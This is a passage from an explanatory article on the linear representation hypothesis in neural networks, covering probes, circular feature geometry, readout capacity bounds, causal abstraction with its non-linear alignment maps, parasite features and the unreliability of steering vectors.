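Millidge suggested several possible causes. Training favours simple solutions, and linear ones are simple. Features that add up are easy to combine in new ways, which helps a network generalize. The usual activation functions are also nearly linear. Finally, very wide networks may train in the lazy regime. Readers objected that lazy networks learn almost no features, and Millidge agreed that the specifics of this last explanation are wrong.

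One reader proposed checking whether f(kx) equals kf(x) for a trained network. Millidge replied that the claim was about the internal features and guessed that these were about 90% linear, but called the number uncalibrated. Another reader suspected that researchers find linear structure because they know linear methods best. Millidge had similarly worried in the essay that people may notice only the linear features, and that selecting models with linear tools could push dangerous behaviour into the features those tools miss.

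### Circles, spirals and shells

The table gives some of the cases that Lee and colleagues collected.

| What the network represents | Networks | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 Small, Pythia | Direction |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Llama 2, Pythia | Directions |
| Days of the week, months | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B | Circle |
| Numbers in two-digit sums | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Spiral |
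| Position of a token | Small recurrent networks | Nested shells |
| Which person runs a company | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | None found |

The two models in the last row do linearly represent which city is a country's capital. The names of a country and its capital occur together more often in text, so frequency may affect whether a linear representation forms.

A circle is a problem because no single axis puts the seven days in order. If Monday is at the point (1, 0) and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on, the first coordinates from Monday to Sunday are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62. Tuesday and Sunday get the same value, and so do Thursday and Friday. But a linear probe can still recognize any single day, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six.

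The circle refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. It may still fit the definition some researchers use, which allows a feature to occupy several dimensions as long as it can be added and scaled. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they knew of no pretrained large language model that carries out a step of its computation with a truly non-linear representation.

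The recurrent networks are a clearer exception. They had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They encode each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. If the same symbol occurs twice, both vectors lie on the same line and differ only in size, so no fixed direction corresponds to "the symbol in second place".

### A concept that only a non-linear probe can read

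A probe's success can depend on the choice of concept. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of Othello games and probed it for the pieces on the board. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

An idealized version with four points shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations contain two numbers. The first, m, is 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, t, is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black when m and t are equal, so its colour is an exclusive-or of the two.

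| m | t | Colour | Linear score, 2m + t | Non-linear score, \|m + t\| − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Black | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | White | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | White | −1 | −1 |

If we pick one black case and one white case at random, the linear score is higher for the black one exactly half the time. Other weights do no better, apart from ties, so a linear probe is at chance by this measure. With a threshold that cuts off one corner, it can still classify three of the four cases correctly, so 75% accuracy does not show that the network stores colour linearly.

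The non-linear score is always correct, and a probe with two ReLU units can compute it, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). But the network in this example stored m and t without computing the colour, and the probe computed it by combining them.

### How much a probe should be allowed to do

A more powerful probe can find concepts that a linear one misses, but it is also more likely to compute the answer itself or to memorize it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect memorization. Suppose a probe has to identify each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word instead gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which.

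Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. If a non-linear probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is 5 points. A linear probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, so its result is better evidence about the network. But control tasks do not detect every problem. The two-unit probe for colour is too small to memorize many random labels, so it would have high selectivity even though it computes the answer itself.

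On some data, the choice between linear and non-linear probes makes little difference. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared ways of detecting concepts in the final layer of three image models in *SWORDBENCH*. They included two non-linear probes to see what linear methods miss: a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a pretrained transformer for tabular data. Some linear methods separated the concepts about as well as the non-linear probes did.

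This supports the weak form of the hypothesis for those concepts and that layer, but provides little evidence about earlier layers. Each probe also had at most 500 examples with its concept and 500 without it, which may be too few for a non-linear probe to show an advantage.

### How many features a linear readout can recover

In theory, non-linear readouts can recover far more. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions aⱼ, each multiplied by the feature's value zⱼ:

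h = Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ

Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each value. For feature i and a probe vector bᵢ, the reading is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), with the sum running over all other features j.

The second term is interference. Suppose there are m features, at most k are active at once, and their values lie between −1 and 1. The total interference stays below ε if each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is smaller than ε/k in absolute value. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be about k²/ε². Keeping the overlap this small for every pair of the m features multiplies this by a factor of log m, so d has to be about k² log m/ε².

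Garg and colleagues prove that, for m features with at most k active at once and a fixed error tolerance ε, about k² log m neurons are enough for linear readout and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. According to earlier results, only about k log(m/k) neurons are needed for a non-linear readout that finds the feature values with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce the activations exactly. With a million features, raising the number of active features from 10 to 20 roughly doubles the neurons needed for non-linear readout, but multiplies the number needed for linear readout by three to four.

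With either readout, a layer can hold far more features than neurons if few features are active at once. But each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so the network cannot use a feature in a single step if only a long search can recover it. Adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe does not help much.

### Readable and used

A successful probe shows that activations carry information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. Geiger and colleagues set three separate conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent it.

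Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested the difference in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. For each prompt they built two attribution graphs, one tracing the model's next token and the other a linear probe's score. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph.

| Concept | Features removed | Probe score, before and after | Prompts with a changed next token |
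|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Only in the probe's graph | 102.5 to 41.3 | 0% |
| Toxicity | Only in the token's graph | 102.5 to 101.8 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Only in the probe's graph | 41.87 to 29.84 | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Only in the token's graph | 41.87 to 41.84 | 100% |

The separation is clear for toxicity. A model can represent a quotation in a harassment report as toxic and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed". The separation is weaker for truthfulness, and in a smaller Llama model, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe hardly changed even the probe's score. The graphs also shared many features, and removing the shared features changed the next token in 38% of the toxicity prompts. The test covers only one token, so a concept that doesn't affect that token could still influence the rest of the answer.

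### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction uses interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

In one task with four objects, the answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the objects A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no".

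The researcher then runs the algorithm on a second input, D, E, F, F, whose first pair does not match, and copies only that result into the first run. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the answer becomes "yes". This swap is called an interchange intervention. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the part of the activations that is supposed to hold the first pair's result from the second run into the first. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", the network and the algorithm agree on that trial. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which they agree.

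Networks rarely store such a variable in a few separate units, so researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the activations so that a few of the new numbers hold the variable. They swap those numbers and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Most studies restrict φ to rotations or other linear functions, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

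### Any network, any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction the test becomes trivial. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some alignment map gives perfect agreement under all interchange interventions. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
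- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because each input produces a different pattern of activations, the map can in effect look up the input, store the algorithm's variable in one number and use the remaining numbers to record which input it was. After a swap, the inverse map converts the new combination of numbers into activations that produce the answer the algorithm would give. The map itself performs the algorithm's computation, just as the non-linear probe computed the colour of the Othello piece.

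Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, because building it takes complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect agreement with untrained networks

The experiments tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. The first used a small three-layer network that had learned the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, agreement with the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the results for the separate pairs are easiest to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer supported that conclusion. The most complex maps reached over 80% agreement even on an untrained network with random weights.

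The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts resembled the earlier sentence about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

Non-linear maps reached 100% agreement with randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes a network that solves the task. The two smallest models failed to learn the task even after full training. These maps could still align them with the algorithm, but less accurately than before training.

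The complexity of the map did matter when Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with eight layers agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect agreement only later. The agreement of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. So how simple a map can be and still succeed seems to depend on what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

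The dilemma in the title is that a linear map can miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find variables that the network does not have. Probing researchers faced the same trade-off. Besides control tasks, they tried several remedies, such as reporting a probe's accuracy together with a measure of its complexity, but they never agreed on one.

### Limits on the map

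One possible limit is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names. Agreement was low, which suggests that the maps had memorized facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues also recommend judging such explanations by generalization and prediction. They hold that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on the kinds of map one allows. A rotation was enough for the task with two pairs of objects.

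*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes three further safeguards, which reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Each variable of the algorithm gets a separate group of variables in the system under study, maps that ignore real causal influences lose points, and testers change several variables at once to expose interactions.

Restricting maps to linear functions is not a complete solution either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and pass the test. Suppose g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" and has no effect on the next verb. A second number, n, makes the verb plural if it is above zero, and it is −1 for both words. Now rewrite the activations as

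u = g  and  v = n − 2g

This map is linear and invertible. For "man", u is −1 and v is 1. Copying u from "woman" changes u to 1, and converting back gives n = v + 2u = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The connection between gender and the verb exists only in the map, even though the result makes gender appear to control the verb.

Sutter and colleagues found a map of this kind in Pythia-1B and another in Llama 3.1 8B for a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with the carry from a sum that has none should change the answer to 81. Rotations had not done this reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. However, when they removed the two dimensions they had found with this map, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model therefore hardly needs those dimensions to add, although other parts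 may have compensated for the loss.

### When adding a direction fails to steer

If a concept is a direction, adding that direction to the activations should strengthen the concept in the model's output. This is called steering. A common method takes pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and averages the differences between their activations. Researchers then add this average, the steering vector, to the activations while the model writes.

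Steering along the vector that best reads a concept can also change other concepts. Suppose a = (1, 0) is the direction for "cat" and a′ = (1, 1) is the direction for "happy". The probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" each read their feature without interference from the other. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the probe vector for "cat" instead raises "cat" by 2 but lowers "happy" by 1. Garg and colleagues show more generally that the directions for representing and reading a feature can differ.

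A single vector also fails if the concept is not a direction. For days arranged in a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives a point outside the circle that is still closest to Thursday rather than Friday. No fixed vector can advance every day correctly, but a rotation can, and it is also a linear operation.

Steering often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences averaged to make the steering vector pointed in similar directions. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each of them. But (1, 3) and (1, −3)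 average to (1, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.32 with each, so it leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers in either pair.

Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Seven styles of training prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar overall success, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but ambiguous training questions could also make the activation differences point in different directions.

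Zaigrajew and colleagues tested removing concepts from the activations of image models. For a direction v of length 1, they replaced the activations h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the reading along v to zero. Ideally, this should not change the model's accuracy on images without the concept. A linear support vector machine was especially good at separating images with and without a concept, but removing its direction still affected accuracy on images without the concept, often more than removing directions found with sparse autoencoders did.
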